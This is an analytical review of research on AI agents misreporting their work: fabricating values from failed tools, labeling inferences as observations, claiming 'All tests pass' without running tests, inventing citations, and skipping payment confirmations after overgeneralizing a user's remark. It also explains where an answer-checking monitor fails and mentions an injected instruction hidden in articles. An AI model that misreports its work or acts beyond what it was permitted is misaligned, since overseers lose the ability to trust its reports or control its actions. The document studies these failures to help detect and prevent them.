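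The *monitor* in the bottom row is a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, combined with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews the agent's steps and can send it a correction. When the agent submits its final answer, the code takes over:

1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
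2. It looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value that it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.

A model then checks only whether the remaining answers address the question. An agent whose answer is rejected can revise it once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily make a correct run fail.

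The researchers gave most of this job to code because a model did it badly. In an early version, they asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Code can make mistakes too. Gurram tested a simpler rule that blocked any answer containing a number that didn't appear in any tool output. The rule wrongly flagged list numbers and parts of dates, and in a matching run without it, the agent got only about a quarter of the blocked tasks wrong.

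Even with the full monitor, nearly a third of the partial-data runs ended in fabrication. The monitor activates only after an error, and a truncated result contains no error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The check in code misses truncated results too, because recalculating the revenue from the rows in the log also gives $32,000.

### How newer models report their own work

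The agents in these experiments are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Most of the evidence about those models comes from their developers' own tests, which usually measure honesty more broadly.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code summaries resemble the notes an agent writes at the end of a session, so this large improvement is relevant here. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category includes much more than misreported results, so the comparison supports only a general impression that models are getting better.

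The problem persists in daily use. Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5 and found six recurring kinds of failure. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In a note, a guess presented as fact is an assumption or inference labeled "observed".

### A status line before the answer

The most effective remedy in either tool-failure study, and the easiest to apply, was an instruction added by Sethi and colleagues. It told the model to begin its response with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", using FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value, and to give its answer on the next line.

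The share of dishonest responses to the same 688 requests fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). Ninety-two responses went from dishonest to honest, and one went from honest to dishonest. The rate was 4.51% and 6.54% with two other instructions to verify the tool's output, which included no failure status for the model to report.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. That fits the results, but other features of their instruction may also have helped. It makes the model judge the tool's output before writing any value, whereas a model that adds a label afterwards might just justify what it has already written. The instruction also lists kinds of bad output to look for, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The list covers six of the benchmark's eight failure types, but an agent in real use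 will encounter failures that nobody anticipated.

The gains were smaller in the agent frameworks. With the status line added to their prompts, the dishonest rate for CrewAI fell from 28.29% to 6.09%, measured on the half of the subject areas held back for testing. On the full set, the rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

#### How accurate the flag was

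The study's summary describes the flag as faithful in 99.7–99.9% of declarations. This figure covers only the responses marked FAILED, and since every tool call in the benchmark failed, all of those flags were bound to be true. The researchers therefore measured how often the answer below the flag was an honest report, not how accurate the flag was. The flag also indicates only that the call failed, and they saw a few responses in which a correct FAILED was followed by a false explanation.

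Models that wrote FAILED almost never went on to state a value. Responses without the flag were fabrications 45.8–49.1% of the time, so a harness should treat a missing flag as a warning.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would write FAILED when the data was good, so a model that always wrote FAILED and declined to answer would have scored 100%. In an agent's notes, a false FAILED is the less harmful error, but an agent that distrusted every result would never finish its work.

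#### What this means for labels on notes

This is the most encouraging evidence so far on whether a model that invents facts also invents the labels. The model presented unusable output as fact in one response out of seven, but when it had to label the output first, it nearly always recognized the failure, and having to choose a label changed what it wrote next.

The conditions were close to ideal, however. To set the flag, the model only had to answer one yes-or-no question about one call, with the output still in the context. An agent that labels its notes at the end of a long session does so after the kind of delay that made labels so unreliable in the word-pair experiments. It would be safer for the model to write the flag straight after each call and for the harness to store it with the log entry, so that a note written hours later can take its label from the log.

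The flag also depends on the damage being visible in the tool's output. Query B returned 30 readable orders, and if the tool didn't mention the other 30, the model would have good reason to write OK.

For that case, Sethi and colleagues propose that the harness turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model sees them. It could replace "[REDACTED]" with an error, or report a result as incomplete when it contains fewer rows than matched the query. The payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues suggests that this would work. When agents received a plain refusal instead of misleading partial data, they fabricated less than half as often. They also solved more of the tasks, 60.5% against 42.0%, because they looked for the answer elsewhere. The harness can only do this for damage that a program can recognize, such as missing rows. It could not detect, for example, that two cartons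 leaked last week.

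## Whether inferences are written down as observations

Even when a tool returns a correct result, an agent can draw a conclusion from it and record that conclusion in its notes as if the tool had returned it.

### How far a note can go beyond the log

The grocery agent could write any of these notes from its log:

| Kind of note | Example | What the log holds | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|
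| Quotation | The stock query returned "12 cartons". | A: 12 cartons | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | The shop has a dozen cartons of oat milk. | A: 12 cartons | New wording |
| Calculation | The output left out half of the open orders. | B: 60 matched, 30 shown | A division |
| Generalization | The order query always stops after 30 rows. | B: one call that stopped after 30 | The assumption that other calls behave the same way |
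| Causal explanation | The product-sheet query timed out because the server was overloaded. | C: a timeout | A cause |
| Claim of absence | No oat milk is on order. | B: none in the 30 orders shown | The assumption that the other 30 contain none either |

The label "observed" fits the first two notes, which a reader can confirm by looking at entry A, but not the calculation, which the agent had to work out. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation, but they can't confirm from the log that the server was overloaded. The label "inferred" covers both the calculation and the guess about the server.

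A wrong generalization can stop an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call always returns errors, so it never makes the call again and never finds out that it works. The grocery agent could make the same mistake after a single timeout.

Causal explanations need more evidence than agents usually have. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) is a test in which agents investigate a simulated world. An agent gets credit for finding a cause only if it took a reading before and after its own action and nothing else that happened in between could explain the change, and a single timeout falls far short of that standard.

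The right label for a claim of absence depends on how complete the search was. If query B had returned all 60 orders, "none of them is for oat milk" would be close to a direct observation.

### Why annotators disagree about the boundary

In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had annotators trace sentences in summaries and answers back to their source sentences. The annotators marked each link as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference or other. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the language and the number of documents, kappa was 0.60–0.74 for identifying the source sentences but 0.49–0.62 for labelling the type of link.

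One likely reason is that ordinary wording implies things it doesn't state. The shop's owner wrote, "The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays now." Suppose the agent notes that the wholesaler has changed its delivery day. Annotators will call this note a paraphrase if they think "now" states the change, and an inference if they think "now" only implies it.

Definitions also vary. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reuse three of these categories in *GenProve* but count a close paraphrase as a quotation, while Zhu and colleagues would call it compression. That difference doesn't affect source labels, because "observed" covers both quotation and compression. The boundary between compression and inference does matter, because it is roughly the boundary between "observed" and "inferred". If careful people often disagree about where that boundary lies, we can't expect a model's labels to match the reference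 perfectly.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

The text games in which Liu had agents pass notes to each other allow a strict check on generalizations, because the true rules are known. A model that had the rules sorted the claims in the later notes into true rules, false claims and records of a single game. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

| Games | True rules | False claims | Records of a single game |
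|---|---|---|---|
| The ten where relying on notes cost the most progress | 16% | 18% | 65% |
| Ten where it cost nothing | 44% | 8% | 48% |

In the harder games, the agents mostly recorded events, so their main weakness was generalizing too little. But when they did generalize, they were often wrong. If most of the false claims were attempts at rules, about half of the rules in the harder games were false, compared with about 15% in the easier ones.

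These errors often stayed in the notes. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a wrong statement in its next note 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time; for GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%. Across all the games, though, their later notes misstated only 6% and 4% of the facts on Liu's checklist, respectively, and missing rules were a much bigger problem than wrong ones.

A rule that an agent draws from one episode can fail when the agent applies it elsewhere. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent wrote a lesson after each task, and the researchers tested the lesson on other cases. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm just outside their proper range, and broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science lab whose memory contained advice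 to use a heat source for every task that involved changing a substance's state, although some of those tasks required freezing.

A false rule can spread further when agents share their notes. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes a design in which agents vote on rules for a common library. Two votes in favor are enough to entrench a false rule, which the agents then apply to every task.

### Requests and remarks that become standing facts

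Agents also generalize from what people tell them. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with a reply like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

Depending on the model, 69–94% of the notes contained a standing rule. One read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of the 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the user's instruction on a five-level scale, which runs from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The average gap was about two levels. The user's phrase "keep asking" could refer to more than one file, but the instruction hardly extends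 to payments.

Liang and colleagues then gave agents these notes in simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment configuration. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. Agents that received the original conversation instead of notes also skipped checks, in 10–60% of runs, even though the conversation showed that the user had been talking about a minor chore. Agents can therefore overgeneralize when reading a record as well as when writing one.

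The user gave permission for a chore, and the agent inferred that it applied everywhere. The right label for the rule is therefore "inferred", with the user's actual words beside it as "told". But an agent would probably label such a note "told", because the user said something similar.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a passing remark would end up in an assistant's memory. While asking for help with something unrelated, such as a dinner menu, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The assistant then wrote notes about the user. The remark appeared in the notes in every episode for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash, in 99% for GPT-6 Luna and in 78% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In control episodes without the remark, the notes described such a trait 0–5% of the time.

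These percentages measure how often the models stored the remark, whether or not they exaggerated it. GPT-6 Luna, for example, wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", which is close to what the user said. It then added an instruction to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. The user never asked for that, so the note combines what the user said with what the model inferred.

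The effect on later answers was smaller than one might expect from the storage rates. Four of the five models left out important information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. Some of this increase came from having had an earlier conversation at all. Compared with the same conversation without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

Overgeneralization was clearer in another control condition, where the user asked for a two-line summary of one news article and GLM-5.3 Flash noted in 45% of episodes that the user preferred brief answers. Cahyono also tested articles that contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time, so their notes were wrong about both who had said it and what the user wanted.

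### Work reports that go beyond the work

Coding agents usually finish with a report, which a later session may use as its record of what happened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. That figure includes claims that the records contradict and claims that are broader or more certain than the records justify, though the second kind may still be true.

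In one session, the user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. But the new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had observed its edit and only inferred the result, but it reported both as fact.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of these claims. The other categories were misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. Users may be more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong technical explanation, so the true share of faulty explanations could be higher.

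*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. It had seen output about the tests, but none that showed whether they passed.

The same confusion affects what agents do. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required them to establish certain facts before acting, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Reading that one charge was $49.99 didn't establish the amount of another, even if the two matched. When agents acted in single-action tasks, they did so before they had all the required evidence 37–67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

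The researchers also withheld a decisive record from three of the agents, which still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. The timing of those calls isn't always clear, but the agents often seem to have treated checking something as if that confirmed it.

Agents can do much better when someone asks them directly whether the evidence is sufficient. For three agents, Lin and colleagues turned the same tasks into questions about whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. Each agent answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, but completed at most 52% of the tasks correctly when it had to gather the evidence and act itself. This gives some reason to ask for a source label as a separate judgment, though answering a question about a prepared case is easier than doing the whole task.

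#### An invented plan

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes an agent that came to work from a mistaken belief about its task. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to audit 64 files in 16 phases. The harness kept the agent's context so small that it had to compact the history 138 times.

Late in the run, the agent was working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206". Neither the phase nor the files existed. The agent had invented a numbering that looked like a continuation of the real one, and each summary repeated it. The agent skipped two real phases, audited finished files again under the invented numbers, and searched old transcripts 37 times for a specification that never existed. Compaction never corrected the mistake because the summarizer worked from the agent's existing assumptions.

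This was a single run of a small model under extreme conditions, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates how mislabeling the source of a note can do more harm than getting a fact wrong. An agent has little reason to question a task plan, because the plan normally comes from the user. If the summary had marked the numbering as the agent's own inference, the agent would have had a reason to check it against the original instructions later.

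### Whether models can mark their own inferences

None of these studies tests whether an agent's "observed" or "inferred" label is correct. Liu checked whether the notes were true, Yang and colleagues whether the records supported them, and Liang and colleagues whether they were too broad. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) checks at each step whether a research agent's stated beliefs fit the evidence it has received so far.

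The log can fully support a note that is still an inference, such as the note that the output left out half of the open orders. A test of *textual entailment*, which checks whether one text follows from another, would pass this note with either label, "observed" or "inferred".

Linking a note to a log entry doesn't guarantee that the entry supports the note either. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ties each of an agent's claims to an exact passage in its source. The software rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with. But it used simple word matching to check whether a passage supported a claim, and it accepted all 16 claims designed to share words with the source without following from it.

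The closest tests of the labels themselves use the categories of quotation, compression and inference. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the links between finished texts and their sources. Of 672 true inferences, it labeled 299 correctly and 311 as compression. If compression counts as "observed", GPT-4o would have given that label to at least 46% of the inferences. It had an advantage because it had produced the first draft of the reference labels, which people then corrected. It is also an old model, and it was labeling text that it hadn't written.

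Wei and colleagues tested models that label their own sentences as they write. Each model answered a question from a set of documents and ended every factual sentence with a tag giving the source sentence and the type of link. In the table below, "exact match" is an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of the model's tags that matched the reference with the share of reference tags that the model produced. The last three columns show a model judge's scores, from 0 to 5, for each type of link.

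| Model | Exact match | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

All four models' answers scored close to 4 out of 5 for text quality, so a reader couldn't have guessed from the writing that the tags were unreliable. Inference has the lowest score in every row. Training roughly tripled the small Qwen model's inference score, but it was still far below the model's quotation score.

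These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of source labels. A tag fails the exact match if it names the wrong sentence, even when the type of link is right. The judge also penalized a missing type, so a model that never wrote "inference" would score near 0 in the last column. An agent with that habit would mark every inference in its notes as an observation, which is the error in question. The conditions were otherwise favorable, because the sources were still in the context and the model wrote each tag right after the sentence.

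Tests in Turkish suggest the same thing. Turkish has one past-tense ending associated with direct evidence and another associated with indirect evidence. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) varied how trustworthy a source was and recorded which ending models chose. Even when the models had only two options, the effects were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of models. People showed a stable effect on the same task, according to a summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). But trust in a source isn't the same as direct access to the evidence, and linguists still disagree about whether the "direct" ending marks evidence at all.

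Some memory systems already have models mark inferences in their notes. In the prompt used to extract facts from documents in *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), the model must label a fact "High" confidence if it is explicitly stated, "Medium" if it is discussed but not finalized, and "Low" if it is inferred. This combines source and confidence in one field, so even a sound calculation would get "Low".

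Liu tried something similar in the text games, asking GPT-6.1 Sol to mark each rule as verified or unverified and to record anything it couldn't explain. When notes were limited to 1,500 characters, later agents scored 3.49 out of 5 with these notes and 3.83 with ordinary ones. The experiment covered only ten games and measured the agents' progress, so it can't show whether the marks were wrong or the later agents ignored them.

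Longer notes helped much more. Ordinary notes of 300 characters led to a score of only 1.65. Liu suggests they did better because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. If the oat milk note included the number of orders the agent had read, an agent in the next session could see the gap even if the label was wrong.

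## What citation studies show about naming a source

A citation is a source label that anyone can check by looking up the cited paper or web page, while nobody outside the grocery can confirm a note marked "observed". Researchers have therefore checked far more citations than agents' notes, and their citation audits are the largest body of evidence on whether models name their sources correctly.

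Suppose the grocery agent reports that unopened oat milk keeps for nine months and cites a product sheet. The citation could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | In the shop | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | There is no such product sheet | Search for the source |
| Unsupported claim | The sheet exists but gives seven months, or no shelf life at all | Read the source |
| Citation added afterwards | The sheet gives nine months, but the model recalled the figure from training and then attached the sheet | Change the figure in the sheet and see whether the answer changes |

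Software can search for a source cheaply, so the largest audits measure only invented ones.

### Invented references

Early chatbots often invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then searched for all 636 works the models cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's didn't exist. Almost all of the invented articles named a real journal, which made them look plausible.

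Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned off retrieval and asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The prompt told the models not to fabricate, but it also required exactly ten references, so a model that could recall only six could not follow both instructions.

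In the same set of references, nearly half of the invented ones had an identifier, such as a PubMed number, that made them look checkable. These included all eight of DeepSeek's. The models left out the identifier for 54.1% of the invented references and 26.0% of the others, so a missing identifier is a weak warning sign.

Access to search seems to help, because a model that can copy a reference from its context has less to make up. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT 70 questions about orthopedic guidelines five times each, with web search available. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.13% were fabricated, counting any real work missing from PubMed as a fabrication. 49% were correct in every detail, and many of the wrong titles blended those of similar studies. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence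 across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 references from a clinical tool that retrieves sources before it answers, and none was confirmed as invented. These studies used different questions and counting rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Models with search still invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten search-equipped models and research agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy, so the count would include some real pages that were never archived. The rate of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's research agent. OpenAI's research agent had a low rate, 3.5%, possibly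 because it cites only pages it has visited, though Rao and colleagues couldn't confirm this from outside.

Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests web addresses and had them answer 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify every link, mostly because some websites block automated visits. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

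#### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with bibliographic databases. Some real references always fail to match, for example because of a garbled title, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since chatbots came into wide use. They estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In the biology preprints they traced to journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication.

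Invented references have quickly become more common in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, and in one of every 277 from early 2026. The audit's software had a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably real.

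These figures are far lower than the rates for chatbots, but they don't measure how often models err. Many authors don't use AI to find references, and some of the others remove the invented ones. Expert readers also miss some invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted after three to five reviewers had read each one.

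Audits can also be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects his earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Most of those failures occurred because his software misread the PDF files. When he took the references from the papers' source files instead, he found 13 invented ones among 9,012, or 0.14%.

Nine of the 13 combined parts of real works. One had the correct identifier for a real paper but an invented author list and an altered title. A program that checked only whether the identifier existed would have approved it. An agent's note could fail in the same way if it named a real entry in the tool log but misreported the entry's contents.

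### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link shows only that the page exists. Someone has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

In medicine, a system called SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) automated that reading. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because a single unsupported statement makes a response fail.

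*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025) reports a test that comes closer to source labeling. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and they graded all 1,600 responses by hand.

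The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, so the lack of a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was correct. The products have changed a great deal since the study, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tools also had to find the source themselves, whereas an agent writing a note has usually just read it.

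Newer agents cite relevant pages but often misreport them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports in response to 130 queries. Their software extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page supported the sentence. The researchers calibrated this judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions. These are the results for six of the models:

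| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too pessimistic. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model hadn't meant to attribute to that page. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The software cut each page to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. If it did the same for the fact check, the judge would have missed any support further down the page.

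These problems can't easily explain the drop in supported citations that Onweller and colleagues found when they let agents search for longer. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained valid and relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages as they gathered more material. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either problem could also affect an agent that writes its notes at the end of a long session.

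Many citations support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real works. A model graded 37.4% of them as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting it partly and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second grader, Claude Opus, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The partly supported claims resemble the notes in which a model adds an inference to an observation and labels both "observed".

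In the same test, citing the wrong paper had no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. If that holds more widely, a wrong source label is weak evidence that the content is false, though the test may have missed a link. How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was accurate in 93.7%.

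### Citations added after the answer

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model is supposed to answer from these passages and cite them, but it may have already learned the answer in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of *post-rationalization*, in which a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is *correct*, because the document supports the claim, but not *faithful*, because the answer didn't depend on the document.

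A model's decision to cite a passage can be separate from whether that passage was the source of its statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found this separation in a retrieval-based model.

#### Changing the source to see whether the answer changes

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. Their method works as follows:

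1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. Software finds a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. It replaces that value with a false one everywhere in the passages and their titles.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false value, it relied on the passages. If it repeats the original value, it relied on memory.

The researchers used 800 factual questions and six small, fairly old models. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. The other four cited a passage almost as often when they had ignored the passages as when they had used them:

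| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

If these citations were source labels, nearly all of the models' recalled facts would have carried the label "observed".

The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2–5 years, Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory instead of the text in 8.5% of cases. When they moved it by 120–200 years, the model did so in 17.6% of cases. The test therefore partly measures how a model responds to a conflict between its memory and the text. When the two agree, the share of answers that come from memory could be higher or lower.

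Qwen2.5-14B handled the conflict better in about a quarter of all cases. Its answers in those cases included the value from the passage, the value from its memory, and an objection that the passage seemed to be wrong. A later reader of a note written this way could tell which figure the agent had read and which it had recalled.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard textual-entailment checker, which did no better than chance at separating the memory answers from the others, even though the altered passages contradicted the remembered values. In ordinary use this failure would be unavoidable, because a passage that agrees with a remembered fact does support it. A plain text search would have worked much better on the altered passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value in none of the 35 memory answers, but in 96.5% of the cited answers based on the passages.

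Training a model to give correct answers doesn't ensure that it cites the sources it used. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared a model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. About one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from the passage or from memory, so this training doesn't reward a model for citing what it used.

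### Comparing the model's internal states

If the product sheet gives nine months and the model learned the same figure in training, it will write the same sentence whichever source it uses, so a reader can't tell from the sentence where the figure came from. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named their paper, *The Attribution Blind Spot*, after this problem. They looked for evidence of the source inside the model, an idea they took from research on reality monitoring in people.

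Yu and colleagues ran each model twice on the same task, once with a passage in its context and once without. At each chosen layer of the network, they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. They then reduced the difference between the two runs to one number:

$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0}) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell^{c}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ with the passage, $h_\ell^{0}$ is the hidden state without it, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which the difference between the two varies most across a sample of passages. A large $s_\ell$ means the passage moved the hidden state far in that direction. A simple classifier used the $s_\ell$ values and a few measures of the model's output to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

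The researchers scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen passage from the training data above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.84. Methods based only on how predictable the passage was to the model scored 0.55–0.60. Removing the output measures barely changed the results, so the hidden states contained almost all of the useful information.

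The test doesn't show whether a model used the passage, because a model can rely on a familiar passage or answer from memory when the passage is new. Yu and colleagues say their method can detect a difference between groups of passages but can't identify the source of any single output.

Even that difference may exist partly because the classifier learned to tell older Wikipedia articles from newer ones. The supposedly unseen passages dated from after February 2018, but all nine models came out in 2024, so their developers had probably trained them on many of those passages too. The classifier also worked on a collection of books, with an AUC of 0.84–0.97, but its AUC fell to 0.48–0.55 on another set of Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way that set divides seen from unseen text, but a classifier that relied on the age of the articles could fail there as well.

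Abbas and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared ten detection methods. The best one measured how much the passages changed the probability of the disputed value. It reached a mean AUC of 0.79, but using it to flag answers didn't make the citations more honest. It mostly detected whether the model could answer without the passages, and a model that can do so may still take its answer from them. These methods also need a model's probabilities or hidden states, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

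### From public citations to private notes

A reader can open a cited paper months later to check it, but can't do the same with a note marked "observed on Tuesday". Rerunning the stock query won't show what the agent saw, because the shop will have sold some oat milk since then. Only a stored tool log can show that, and the note has to include the log entry's number. A program could then catch an invented source as easily as Rao and colleagues' tool caught dead links.

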